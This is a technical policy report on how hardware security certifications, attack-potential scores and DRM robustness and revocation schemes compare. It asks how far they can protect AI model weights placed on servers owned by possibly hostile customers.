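- **Expertise:** an expert earns only 2 points for identification and 3 for exploitation, compared with 5 and 4 for smart cards.
- **Samples:** even the first sample earns points, from 1 for a non-functional unit to 4 for one that works in normal service. The points rise with the number of units, up to five times as many for more than ten.
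- **Window of opportunity:** this factor replaces open samples. It gives points when an attacker needs access for so long that someone might notice.
- **Bands:** Basic begins at 14 points, Enhanced-Basic at 16, Moderate at 25 and High at 35.

An owner has an unlimited window of opportunity, which means access without any risk of detection, and this adds no points to the score. If an independent guard watched the machine, repeating an attack that takes up to a day would add 3 points.

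The simple card scores higher on this table. Assuming each phase uses one fully operational sample, identification scores 5 for time, 2 for expertise, 4 for the sample and 1 for equipment, a total of 12. Exploitation scores 2, 1, 4 and 2 on the same factors, a total of 9. The sum of 21 falls in the Enhanced-Basic band, one band above the card's smart-card result. The independent guard would raise the sum to 24, which is in the same band.

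The sealed card does worse. This document classes focused ion beam systems as specialised, so the card scores 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 17 for identification and 4 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 15 for exploitation. The total of 32 is rated only Moderate. If the attackers needed three fully operational samples to find the attack, the total would rise to 36, which is rated High. The two extra samples would add no points under the smart-card table.

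| Illustrative attack | Smart-card table | Security-box table |
|---|---|---|
| Simple card | 18, Basic | 21, Enhanced-Basic |
| Sealed card, one sample in each phase | 33, High | 32, Moderate |
| Sealed card, three samples to find the attack | 33, High | 36, High |

Points from the two tables are therefore not interchangeable, and the name of a band means little unless the reader knows which table the laboratory used. The scoring method in the security-box document also has no equivalent of the master-key rule. A laboratory that applied the rule anyway would give the simple card 12 points and no rating.

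Applus+ (2025), a testing company, proposes the security-box approach for electronic control units in cars, which it considers similarly exposed to attack. It calls ENISA's model "mature and effective", but it has a commercial interest in such testing. Nobody has yet shown which of the two tables better predicts attacks on AI servers.

### Effort and the attacker's gain

Attack potential measures what an attack requires but not what the attacker gains. The sealed card's 33 points might represent a few months of skilled work and a machine that costs somewhat more than €200,000. That would deter someone who wants to avoid a small licence fee, but a competitor might consider it cheap if the card protected a model that cost €50 million to train.

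The scale also stops distinguishing between attacks near the top. A €250,000 tool and a €25 million tool earn the same points, and an attack that takes more than four months earns no extra points for time unless it becomes impractical. A High rating therefore sets a minimum effort but does not show whether a well-funded company or a state would find the attack difficult.

The scheme accounts for value mainly by letting others choose the level a product must reach. A separate regulation on product categories (European Commission, 2025) defines secure elements, the chips that hold payment or identity credentials, as designed for at least AVA_VAN.4. A government that restricted AI chips could set a level in the same way, but it would have to estimate the attacker's gain itself.

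What counts as "not practical" also depends on how long the secret stays useful, though its price still doesn't affect the score. ENISA compares two smart cards. The first contains only its own key, which the issuer cancels within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. The second contains keys for the whole system, so an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Where evaluators need a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, which is about how long issuers keep a generation of cards in use. A valuable model is closer to the second card, since nobody can cancel leaked weights.

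### How a score ages

An attack gets easier as tools become cheaper and methods become public. If the price of the ion beam in the example fell below €200,000, it would count as specialised equipment on the smart-card table too. The sealed card would lose 2 points in each phase and drop from 33 to 29, which is Moderate. A product that had passed AVA_VAN.5 would now reach only AVA_VAN.4, even though it had not changed.

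ENISA expects this and promises to update its price table regularly. It also limits how long evaluators can award points for the development of a new type of attack. The months spent inventing the method count towards identification until a date that the certification body sets and the scheme harmonises across countries. From that date, evaluators treat the method as already known.

However, updates can be slow. The tool list for security boxes in version 2 is essentially unchanged from ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), although both versions warn that tools keep getting cheaper. The list still classes a digital oscilloscope as specialised, while the smart-card document classes a low-end oscilloscope as standard.

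The European Commission provides for reassessing certified products when threats change. If a product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. Certifications already under way when a new scoring document takes effect may continue under the old one.

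Withdrawing a certificate warns future buyers but does not strengthen a chip that is already in an owner's server. The owner may even learn from the withdrawal that an attack has become feasible. A bank can respond by replacing its own security modules, but a model developer whose weights are on a customer's machine has to persuade the customer, who may be the attacker, to replace the hardware.

### Who settles the score

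The evaluators propose a score and justify each value in their technical report. The manufacturer, which ENISA calls the developer, can then challenge the score. If the two sides cannot agree, the certification body decides.

Small differences of judgement can change the result. If the evaluators decide that repeating the attack on the simple card takes an expert instead of a proficient person, and a few days instead of one, the exploitation score rises from 7 points to 10 and the total from 18 to 21. The card then moves from Basic to Enhanced-Basic and can pass AVA_VAN.3.

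ENISA limits this discretion with detailed definitions, lists of classified tools and example ratings that certification bodies can provide for reference. If the manufacturer disputes a well-founded extrapolation, the laboratory must run extra tests, which must not replace other planned attacks. ENISA also tells laboratories to rate the difficulty for an outsider who lacks their in-house procedures. This is fair to the manufacturer, but it raises the score, and a well-equipped owner may have equally good procedures.

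Some judgement is unavoidable, because no laboratory can directly measure how long an unknown attacker would need. Discussion with the manufacturer, which knows the product best, can also correct mistakes. But the manufacturer benefits from a higher score, and the party that relies on the restriction may not take part in the discussion. In the hospital's case, the model developer depends on a score that the processor company, the laboratory and the certification body agreed on, possibly before the developer had decided to use that processor.

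## What a security certificate claims and what it assumes

An attack-potential score covers only the attacks that the evaluators considered. The manufacturer sets those limits in the security target, which describes what the product protects, against whom and under which conditions. A certificate confirms that the product meets this target. Two products with the same rating can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist their owner, because one manufacturer may have treated the owner as an attacker and the other as a trusted operator.

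### How to read a certificate

The EUCC is a convenient example because the law specifies what its certificates must contain. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), a manufacturer can write its own security target or base it on a protection profile, which is a template of requirements for one category of product, such as passports.

The target of evaluation is the part of the product that the certificate covers. The certification body has to state whether this is the whole product or only some parts. The European Commission recommends a protection profile for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip, so an AI chip maker could certify the small block that stores the keys and leave out the circuits that compute with the decrypted weights.

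The security target then sets out a security problem in three parts. Threats describe what an attacker might do to something valuable. Organisational policies are rules the product must follow. Assumptions are statements about the product's surroundings that the evaluators accept without testing, and whoever operates the product has to make them true.

Some assumptions exclude most of the threats a product faces. Microsoft spent three years and millions of dollars on a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000, according to lecture notes from Masaryk University. The certificate's protection profile assumed that every computer Windows communicated with was under the same management and followed the same security rules. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar et al., 2023), a statistical study of certified products, mentions a network camera whose certification report assumed there was no attacker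 on the camera's local network. The evaluators therefore probably never tested the network interface, where most buyers would expect an attack.

The assurance level shows how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product. The Common Criteria define seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, each a package of requirements for design documents, development practices and testing. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the manufacturer added requirements beyond the package. The AVA_VAN level, which sets the required resistance to attack, is one item in the package, so a high EAL does not by itself show that a product can withstand an owner who has laboratory equipment.

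EUCC certificates also carry a label, "substantial" or "high", that is easy to misread. "Substantial" covers AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, while "high" covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5. A product with a "high" certificate may therefore have shown resistance only to an Enhanced-Basic attacker, two bands below the attack potential that the scoring tables call High. The certification body atsec lists several products on its *Common Criteria* page simply as "High/EAL4+", so readers cannot tell from the listed rating which of the three AVA_VAN levels each product reached. The level is in the certification report, and also on the EUCC mark if the manufacturer puts one on the product.

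An EUCC certificate is normally valid for at most five years and applies only to products strictly identical to the one the laboratory examined. If a change might weaken the product's security, the laboratory must evaluate the product again. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring residual vulnerabilities, which are known weaknesses that didn't prevent certification because they were too hard to exploit, in case the product's surroundings change. Moving a security module from a bank's guarded computer room to the premises of a customer who wants to defeat it would be such a change.

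A model developer can check most of a certificate's claims and assumptions before choosing a processor. Since December 2025, ENISA has had to publish the security target for each EUCC certificate. Manufacturers may remove confidential design details from the public version, but it must still list all the threats and assumptions in full.

### The security problem for a model on a customer's server

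Suppose a manufacturer wants to certify the server on which the hospital runs an encrypted model, so that the model's developer can rely on it. The security problem might look like this:

- **Assets:** the decrypted weights, the key that decrypts them, and the key with which the server signs its attestation statements.
- **Attacker:** the hospital, or someone acting for it, with administrator rights, permanent access to the server and enough money to buy more servers and destroy them.
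- **Threats:** the attacker reads the weights in memory or on their way to the accelerator chip, works out a key by observing the hardware, reinstalls old software with a known flaw, or extracts the signing key and imitates a genuine server.
- **Policy:** the developer's key service releases the decryption key only to a server that passes attestation.

Security targets for servers commonly include the assumption that the machine stands in a locked room that only trustworthy administrators can enter. Here the attacker is the hospital, which owns the room and appoints the administrators, so accepting the assumption means treating the attacker as trustworthy.

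An evaluator considers whether someone could open the server and tap the memory. Because the evaluation assumes that no hostile person can reach the machine, the evaluator excludes this attack without scoring it, and the server passes. The certificate is correct under that assumption, but the hospital could attempt the excluded attack on the day the server arrives.

Other assumptions are harmless. What matters is who has to make each one true, and whether that party would gain if it were false.

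| Assumption | Who has to make it true | Can the developer rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The server stands in a locked, guarded room | The hospital | No |
| Administrators follow the operating manual | The hospital | No |
| The server's clock and network connection are honest | The hospital | No |
| The factory installed the signing key in secret | The processor company | Yes, if the developer trusts the company |
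| The service that releases the decryption key is well guarded | The developer | Yes |

The manufacturer can fix the security target by deleting the first three assumptions. The server itself then has to provide the protection expected from the room, and the target of evaluation grows to include the casing, the memory and the connections between chips. This makes the server more expensive to build and harder to certify.

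Under EUCC rules, a product can normally reach AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 only if it belongs to the smart-card or security-box group, or follows a protection profile that the Commission has listed for those levels. A server in a sealed, alarmed case might count as a security box. A TEE meets neither condition, so certifying one at those levels would require a national authority to approve the evaluation method as an exception.

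Alternatively, the developer could keep the assumption and have someone other than the hospital make it true, such as an independent data centre with its own guards. The EU took a related approach to digital identity wallets, which run on users' own phones. Under the certification rules published on EUR-Lex, wallet providers should state their assumptions about these phones and take measures to confirm that the assumptions hold in practice. Attestation alone could not confirm the assumption about the hospital's server, because it does not show who is in the room or what they have attached to the machine.

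### Does the scheme count the holder as an attacker?

Whether a Common Criteria or EUCC certificate covers attacks by the hardware's owner depends on the security target. Smart-card evaluators assume that attackers physically have the card, while makers of server software usually assume that the operator is trustworthy.

FIPS 140-3, the current American standard for cryptographic modules, prescribes protective measures instead of asking the manufacturer to describe an attacker. It has four levels, with these physical requirements:

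| Level | Tamper evidence and response | Is the holder an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts, with neither evidence nor response | No |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show traces of tampering | No, since someone else has to inspect the traces |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; if the module has a removable cover or a door, opening it erases the keys | Partly |
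| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any side and erases the keys at once, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Yes |

Under FIPS 140-3, a module made only of software can reach Level 2 at most. According to Encryption Consulting, a security firm, the standard kept the four levels of its predecessor, FIPS 140-2, but added testing for non-invasive attacks at the higher levels. These attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use, leave the casing intact, so an alarm on the casing would not detect them.

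Even Level 4 protects only the module. A certificate for the whole usage control would also have to cover the hardware that runs the decrypted model.

Older FIPS certificates have now lost much of their value. NIST, the American standards institute that runs the programme, allowed FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems until 21 September 2026 and scheduled their certificates to move to a Historical List after that date. The modules still work, but under NIST's definition federal agencies "should not include" historical modules in new purchases, as Allison notes in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*. The change of status reflects a new standard, FIPS 140-3, and does not mean that anyone has broken the older modules. A FIPS 140-3 certificate lasts five years, according to Gervis (2025), in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*.

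Three lighter schemes cover products that would rarely justify a full Common Criteria evaluation:

- **PSA Certified**, which the chip designer Arm started with several laboratories, covers the root of trust in connected devices. Level 1 is a questionnaire that a laboratory checks. At Level 2, the laboratory concentrates on software attacks, so someone who opens the device does not count. Level 3 adds physical attacks.
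- **SESIP**, a GlobalPlatform method for the chips and software on which connected devices are built, offers physical resistance as an optional claim. The holder counts as an attacker only if the manufacturer makes that claim.
- **GlobalPlatform's TEE protection profile** does include an attacker who has the device, and this attacker may be its user. But it limits the attacker's means, so it gives little assurance against an owner who can pay for a specialised laboratory.

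The TEE profile fits the phone app best, because the typical user has the phone but no laboratory. It fits the hospital and the operator of a thousand restricted AI chips less well, because either could afford equipment that the profile does not cover.

### Early breaks of cards and terminals

Researchers have defeated many products that customers or authorities considered tamper-resistant. In their 1996 paper *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn reported that they had exposed a smart card's processor and left it fully working, using $30 worth of materials from a pharmacy. They also reported that a university laboratory had worked out the design of an Intel 80386, then a common computer processor, in two weeks from about six chips. Anderson and Kuhn described successful attacks and did not test a representative sample of products, so their work shows what was possible but not how many products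 were weak.

In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson at Cambridge examined two types of payment terminal that were widely used in Britain and had passed the card industry's security evaluations. They found that a fraudster with simple, cheap tools could record card details and PINs. The terminals protected their own keys well but not the connection to the customer's card, over which many British cards received the PIN unencrypted. An encrypted model can fail in the same way if the processor protects its keys but the weights travel over an unprotected connection.

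### Flaws inside the evaluated scope

Some later failures affected functions that the certificates did cover. ROCA, which researchers published in 2017, was a flaw in how chips made by Infineon generated keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. An attacker could calculate the secret key from the public one without physical access to the device. Matyas and Svenda (2026), in *sec-certs*, a set of slides on the same research project as the 2023 study, put the number of affected devices at more than a billion. The security target claimed that the chip followed the standard method for generating keys, but the chip used Infineon's own unpublished method, which the laboratory and the certification body had accepted.

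ROCA also showed how slowly a warning can spread. Estonia's identity cards contained Infineon's chips. In June 2017, an Austrian company affected by the flaw prompted a notice to all EU members, but the notice named two other products, and the Estonian government did not learn that its own cards were at risk until September. Janovsky and colleagues later searched for certificates connected to the products in the notice and found more than a hundred. They did not find the Estonian card's, because that card contained a different certified chip with the same faulty software library.

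BSI, the German certification body, did not withdraw the affected certificates. It held that it could withdraw a certificate only if it had issued the certificate on false grounds, such as incorrect evidence. Under the stricter EUCC, the certification body must withdraw a certificate if a vulnerability is exploitable at the certified level and the manufacturer cannot fix it.

TPM-Fail, from 2019, concerned trusted platform modules, the chips that store keys on a computer's motherboard. One such chip had both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certificates, but the time it took to create a digital signature revealed information about the secret key. An attacker could exploit this without opening the chip. The TPM-Fail researchers linked the flaw to one Common Criteria certificate, while Janovsky and colleagues found six that matched the vulnerable versions.

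EUCLEAK, an attack that Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab described in 2024, is closer to an owner's attack because it required physical access. It affected another Infineon library, used for example in YubiKey login devices. An attacker needed a few minutes of measurements on the opened device, equipment costing on the order of €10,000, and further analysis. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, during which products with the library went through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations. Laboratories reuse earlier results when they certify a product built on a certified component, so these were not 80 independent searches. Still, the case shows that a weakness can survive repeated professional testing at the top of the scale.

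### Attacks outside the evaluated scope

In other cases, the certified part may have worked as documented, and the weakness lay in how someone used it. The Minerva attack of 2019 recovered signing keys from a certified smart card that relied on a separately certified software library. The library's security target described two sets of functions, one secure and one fast, and listed no protection against power measurements for the fast set. The card's developer had probably used the fast functions by mistake. The library's certificate remained accurate, but the protection depended on the card's developer reading and following the conditions.

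Manufacturers can also place a newly discovered weakness outside the scope of the certificate. Janovsky and colleagues studied 25 maintenance updates (formal notices of small changes to certified products) for products with known vulnerabilities. Several stated that a vulnerability fell outside the target of evaluation but gave the reasons only in an unpublished report. In one case, the vulnerable feature stayed in the product and the manual was changed to ensure that it remained switched off. This may protect a cooperative user, but a hostile owner can switch the feature on.

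After a break, the hardware's owner may have the model weights whether or not the flaw was within the certificate's scope, but the scope affects what the model developer should do next. If the flaw was in scope, the evaluators missed something and the certificate needs review. If it was out of scope, the certificate may still be entirely valid, and the developer chose a product whose claims did not match the threat.

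### What the statistics show

Janovsky and colleagues also matched Common Criteria certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known security flaws. They found at least one vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates (5.4%) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (7.4%). These estimates are low because the matching program could connect only 684 products to the catalogue's product names. In a sample of those matches, 89% were correct.

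The study compared assurance levels with the number and severity of vulnerabilities that became public while a certificate was valid. Products with a higher AVA_VAN level had slightly fewer vulnerabilities, with a rank correlation of −0.08, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation with average severity was stronger, at −0.34. For the overall EAL, only the correlation with severity was statistically significant, at −0.28. Janovsky and colleagues call the severity results strong, though correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained. Manufacturers that aim for a higher level may also be more careful, so the figures do not show that certification caused the difference.

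The larger problem for usage controls is that these correlations leave out smart cards, the products tested most heavily against attacks by their holders. The catalogue listed only two distinct smart-card flaws, ROCA and an attack on Google's Titan login key, because the industry rarely reports flaws there. The most common weaknesses in the remaining products were software errors, such as a program writing past the end of its memory. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a higher level keeps out an owner with a probe and a microscope.

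Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) later studied how certified products depend on one another in *Chain of trust*, using machine learning to classify 2,712 references among 5,394 certified products. About 62% of smart-card products reused a component of another certified product, and at least 10% of the whole ecosystem relied on a dozen components. CHESS, a Czech and Estonian research partnership, lists a 2025 journal version with the same finding. In a March 2026 update, Matyas and Svenda report that the ten most used products are in 16% of active smart cards, and that a flaw in the cryptography of a widely used component would spread to about 70% of the products that depend on it.

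The most widely used components tend to have higher assurance levels, and sharing them lets each laboratory concentrate on what is new. But a flaw in a shared component can become a class break across several manufacturers. A developer that spreads its model over two brands of server to limit this risk should check whether both contain the same certified library. The German and Dutch certification bodies require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months, which limits how outdated the evidence can get but did not expose the flaw behind EUCLEAK.

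### Who chooses and pays the laboratory

The manufacturer selects the laboratory and pays for the evaluation, which often costs hundreds of thousands of euros. Janovsky and colleagues see a conflict of interest, since a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers, but their study did not measure whether payment influences verdicts. Outsiders also find it hard to check the evaluations, because laboratories keep their methods and detailed results confidential.

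The schemes respond by having others supervise the laboratory. In the EUCC, manufacturers may not certify their own products, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's findings before it issues a certificate. For "high" certificates, a national authority must first authorise both the laboratory and the certification body, after interviews and at least one trial project. Experts from at least two certification bodies in other countries assess that certification body at least every five years. National authorities also check at least 4% of certificates each year and can investigate complaints.

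In the American programme, NIST issues the validation itself. The laboratory pays NIST a fee before NIST starts reviewing its report, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. According to the notes to NIST's *IUT List*, the validation programme has no detailed information about a module while it is still at the laboratory.

These safeguards make an obviously careless evaluation risky for a laboratory, but they leave gaps. Under the EUCC, the laboratory that previously evaluated a product normally reassesses it when threats change, which saves work but makes it less likely that someone will question the original judgement. When somebody reports a vulnerability, the manufacturer is the first to assess whether it matters.

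The schemes were not designed for usage controls. In an ordinary market, buyers who discover that a security product is weak can complain or switch suppliers, which gives the manufacturer a reason to want honest testing, but the buyer of a restricted device may prefer it to be weak. If a certification body suspends an EUCC certificate, the manufacturer has to notify the purchasers, but the model developer, who did not buy the server, has to rely on the public announcement.

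A developer with enough bargaining power could ask the manufacturer for the full evaluation report, or pay a second laboratory to attack the product. A chip maker that restricts the use of its own chips has a more direct interest in a strict evaluation. If a government makes certification a condition of sale, the chip maker may want the certificate more than the protection, so the government cannot count on it to seek a strict evaluation.

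### Product classes in the Cyber Resilience Act

Certification under the EUCC is voluntary unless another law demands it. Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU and requires stricter assessment for some categories. Several are relevant to owner-held devices:

| Class | Examples | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Important, class I | Processors with security-related functions | The manufacturer may assess the product itself if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise an independent body must take part |
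| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | An independent body examines the product or the manufacturer's quality system, or the product obtains a European certificate of at least "substantial" level |
| Critical | Smart cards, secure elements and hardware devices with security boxes | The Commission can make certification compulsory; until it does, the class II options apply |

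As adopted, the Act applies these requirements from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, so chips already in customers' servers would not need a new assessment.

A product's class depends on its core function, so a server does not move into class II just because it contains a tamper-resistant processor. An AI accelerator with a small secure block might belong in class I or in neither important class. Even in class II, a manufacturer that chooses certification needs only the "substantial" level, which under the EUCC can mean resistance only to Basic attackers. A model developer that needs resistance to stronger attackers would have to require it by contract.

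The Act also aims to protect a product's users rather than people whom those users might harm. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, defined as those exploited without the permission of the system's owner. If the hospital broke the protection on its own server, the manufacturer would apparently have no duty to report it under that rule.

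## Robustness rules, self-certification and revocation in copy protection

Copy protection has enforced usage controls against device owners for decades. *Bust the Trust*, Patat's (2023) doctoral thesis on Google's Widevine system, traces the idea to 1983, when Ryuichi Moriya patented a scheme for encrypted software that people could share freely but had to pay to unlock. Patat treats the device's owner as the adversary, a legitimate customer who wants to redistribute a film without restrictions.

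Copy protection, which the industry calls digital rights management (DRM), relies mainly on contracts with manufacturers. A television can reach the highest level of a leading system without any outside laboratory testing it.

### Keys in return for promises

A DRM system encrypts films so that only players with the right keys can show them. The licensor, which controls the system, gives keys only to manufacturers that sign its licence. When one company sells the system, it is usually the licensor. For a shared standard, the licensor is often a joint body of manufacturers and content owners, in which consumers have little or no direct representation.

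Manufacturers that sign a licensing agreement accept two sets of rules. Microsoft's *PlayReady Compliance and Robustness Rules (CR&RRs)* explains both for PlayReady, a system that Netflix, Disney+ and Amazon Prime Video use. Compliance rules set out what a product must do, such as block playback of a film after its licence expires. Robustness rules set out how hard it must be to defeat the product's protections.

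Microsoft issues and can revoke the certificates that identify PlayReady devices, according to its *PlayReady Certificates and Certificate Authority*. When a viewer starts a film, the player sends its certificate to the streaming service's licence server. If the server accepts the certificate, it returns the film's key with conditions attached. The studio, as the restricting party, therefore depends on a manufacturer's promise to Microsoft.

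### PlayReady's three levels

Each certificate states a security level, which Microsoft's *Security Level* describes as how robust the player "has claimed to be".

| Level | Intended use | Required protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL150 | Development and testing | None |
| SL2000 | Commercial content, on devices or in apps | Software or hardware |
| SL3000 | The highest-quality commercial content, on devices only | Hardware, with keys and decrypted video inside a TEE |

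A service can send a sharper picture to an SL3000 television than to an SL2000 laptop, or offer the television films still in cinemas. Each licence also specifies a minimum level, and a player below that level must refuse the licence. The player makes this second check itself, so the check works only if the owner has not tampered with the player.

In April 2015, Microsoft added SL3000 to its robustness rules, which grade protection by the tools an attacker would need. Licences of this kind usually count screwdrivers and soldering irons as widely available tools, debuggers as specialised tools, and logic analysers or equipment for taking chips apart as professional hardware tools. The table shows how Microsoft applies these grades to SL3000 components.

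| What the product must protect | Tools that must not work at all | Tools that may work "only with difficulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Device secrets, film keys, video in transit, the secure clock and the update process | Widely available, specialised and professional software tools | Professional hardware tools |
| The last known date, in products that use it to detect a clock someone has turned back | Widely available and specialised tools | Professional software and hardware tools |
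| Confidential design information | Widely available tools | Specialised and professional tools |

Several of these requirements address the backup trick that would let the hospital reset its 1,000-query licence. Nobody may return the update process to an earlier, weaker state. After a reset, the secure clock must not supply a valid time until code inside the TEE sets it again.

For several assets, Microsoft defines "with difficulty" by what a typical consumer could achieve. Even with instructions to follow, such a person should be unable to carry out the attack with professional hardware tools unless they risk badly damaging the product or hurting themselves. In ENISA's terms, this standard covers a layman who follows a published script. If an expert in a well-equipped laboratory extracted a film key, that would not show that the manufacturer had broken the rule.

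### Who reviews the product

PlayReady divides the review between the makers of intermediate and final products. An intermediate product is a component, such as a processor with its TEE software, that another company builds into a final product, such as a television. The component's maker must document a security review of its hardware and firmware and give the documentation to the companies that use the component. It can do the review itself or hire a test house. Microsoft's checklist mostly requires design and code review, with penetration tests for some items.

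The television maker then assesses the whole product itself. Microsoft does not require it to get an outside review at this stage or to show its tests to anyone. Microsoft explains that the SL3000 requirements lie deep in the hardware, where a television maker might be unable to check them. The television maker therefore relies on the component maker's checklist, and the studio relies on both makers.

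### Widevine, AACS and HDCP

Google's Widevine also has three levels, but numbers them in the opposite order. According to *What Is Widevine DRM?*, a guide by the video company Kinescope, L1 devices decrypt in secure hardware and can usually play films in up to 4K. L2, which is rare, uses hardware for part of the work. L3 decrypts in software, and services often limit it to 480 or 540 lines. Fora Soft, a developer of video services, points out that a user cannot upgrade from L3 to L1, because the level depends on the chip and on certification at the factory.

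The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protects Blu-ray discs, and High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts the picture sent from a player to a screen. Their licences also combine compliance and robustness rules and distinguish between common, specialised and professional tools. Unlike PlayReady, neither uses graded levels to decide the picture quality each player receives.

### How this compares with laboratory certification

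| | PlayReady SL3000 | EUCC certificate at the "high" level |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The makers may do all the reviewing themselves | An authorised laboratory tests the product, and a certification body reviews its findings |
| Liability | The maker answers to Microsoft under its licence | The manufacturer can lose the certificate |
| Publicity | Microsoft publishes the rules; the final product's maker need not share its tests | ENISA publishes the security target, with all threats and assumptions |
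| Speed | Depends on the makers' own reviews | About three person-months of testing for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, after the analysis on paper |
| After a break | Licence servers can refuse the device | Buyers receive a warning, but the device keeps working |

Streaming services are also liable under a second set of contracts, their licenses from studios. These commonly require services to meet minimum security standards and report breaches, with financial penalties and the threat of termination, according to Streaming Media's *License-Layer Security*. The service bears these penalties even though other companies built the player and the DRM system. In 2022, when a researcher reported that he could download protected films from a Polish streaming service, Microsoft attributed the problem to the service's settings and another company's player, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft DRM Hack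 Could Allow Movie Downloads From Popular Streaming Services*.

Anyone can download Microsoft's *Robustness Rules for PlayReady Products* (2024), but it is much harder for outsiders to learn whether a product meets the rules. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems for Secure Mobile Content Delivery* (2023), which studies the main systems on phones, tablets and laptops, had to rely on public documents because the systems are closed-source. Patat adds that laws against circumvention long discouraged researchers from reverse-engineering DRM software.

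There are practical reasons to allow self-certification. Manufacturers release new televisions every year, and a licensor that tolerated weak products would risk losing the studios' trust. Laboratory testing doesn't guarantee a better result, as the 14-year-old flaw behind EUCLEAK showed, but it does make someone other than the manufacturer responsible for looking for an attack. Published accounts of DRM breaks don't show how many of them such a search would have prevented, because the products' internal reviews remain secret.

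Independent testing would not help when the restricting party accepts weak devices. Patat examined streaming apps on Android phones and found that they used the TEE when a phone had one but only partly followed Widevine's recommendations on revoking devices. Some services still served phones that no longer received security updates. heise's *Researcher extracts DRM key from Microsoft and downloads Netflix movies* reports that none of the five services one researcher tested on Windows insisted on hardware protection. These services apparently valued a larger audience over the additional security.

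### Class breaks from CSS to HDCP

The Content Scramble System (CSS), which protected DVDs, had to work on players that never went online. In 1999, a group that included Jon Johansen broke it with a key from a software player, according to course slides from the University of California, Santa Barbara. The resulting program, DeCSS, let people decrypt films without a licensed player. This was a class break, because one exposed player put the whole format at risk.

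CSS had no workable revocation. The licensor could have stopped supporting the exposed key on new discs, but an attacker could then have found another, because CSS keys were only 40 bits long. There are about a trillion such keys, and an optimised search takes several seconds on modern systems, according to the slides.

AACS, which appeared in 2005, made revocation part of the design. Each hardware player, or each version of a software player, has its own keys. Each disc carries a block of data that an approved player can use to calculate the key to the film. To revoke a player, the licensor changes the block on new discs so that the player's keys no longer work. Because the change is on the disc, it reaches even players without a network connection.

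In 2007, the AACS licensor revoked keys that hackers had extracted from software players for PCs. Owners of those players had to install an update to watch new releases, whether or not they had ever copied a film. The extracted keys could still decrypt discs already on sale.

Revocation could not repair HDCP after its master key leaked in 2010. The licensor had derived each device's keys from it, so anyone who knew the master key could create valid keys for devices that had never existed. A revocation list can block only the keys on it, and an attacker could always make more. Restoring the protection required a new version with a different root of trust, which did not protect equipment that could not be upgraded.

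### Recent leaks from Widevine and PlayReady

Software-only protection has continued to fail. In 2020, Google acted against a browser extension that could decrypt Widevine L3 film keys, according to TorrentFreak's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub*. Patat and two colleagues later showed that an attacker could easily recover the L3 root of trust, which gave access to any content below HD quality.

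At the end of 2021, someone published scripts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for downloading films from several Widevine-protected services. TorrentFreak (2022) reported that a takedown request covered 934 copies, but others circulated afterwards. Most of the scripts also needed a working decryption module from a licensed player. The publisher offered this module for sale, and it was the part that a licensor could revoke.

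The most detailed account of a slow revocation comes from Security Explorations, Adam Gowdiak's research lab in Poland. In 2022, he showed Microsoft that he could download films from Canal+, a streaming service in Poland, with keys from the service's set-top boxes. *Microsoft Warbird and PMP*, the lab's project page, gives 12 August 2024 as the date the compromised certificate was revoked, two years after Microsoft had acknowledged the compromise. The lab regained access in less than an hour by using the identity of a Windows PC, which the licence server accepted even though the service was meant for set-top boxes.

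That identity came from a separate nine-month project on PlayReady's software protection in Windows. SecurityWeek quotes Gowdiak as saying that an attacker needed only Windows and a subscription. Microsoft acknowledged a problem with "a subset of content" that relied on software protection. Security Explorations wanted to sell its findings, so it had a reason to stress their importance, but it also published film keys that the services could check.

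Gowdiak's lab argues that hundreds of millions of Windows identities make revocation largely irrelevant. This holds for a service that accepts every genuine PlayReady certificate, since an attacker who loses one identity can switch to another. But it goes too far for services that accept only particular devices. A server that had rejected Windows certificates would have stopped an attacker from using one to regain access.

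Hardware protection also had a leak in mid-2025, when a GitHub account published SL2000 and SL3000 certificates. TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions* reports that Microsoft had the SL3000 certificates removed and that Amazon suspended an account for breaking its rules on circumvention. The SL2000 certificates stayed online, although Microsoft (2024) had demanded the removal of two collections of SL2000 material the previous December. Nobody has publicly identified the source of the leak, according to Red Hot Cyber's *PlayReady Certificate Leak Forces Microsoft to Step In to Protect Streaming* (2025). It is therefore unclear whether someone defeated a TEE or obtained the certificates from a careless manufacturer. A robustness review of the device might have prevented an attack on the TEE, but not a leak from the manufacturer.

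### What revocation can reach

Microsoft maintains the PlayReady revocation list and requires companies that run licence servers to update their copies once a week. A server with the current list rejects requests from a revoked device. The device can work again only if the revoked component is replaced or Microsoft removes that component from a later list.

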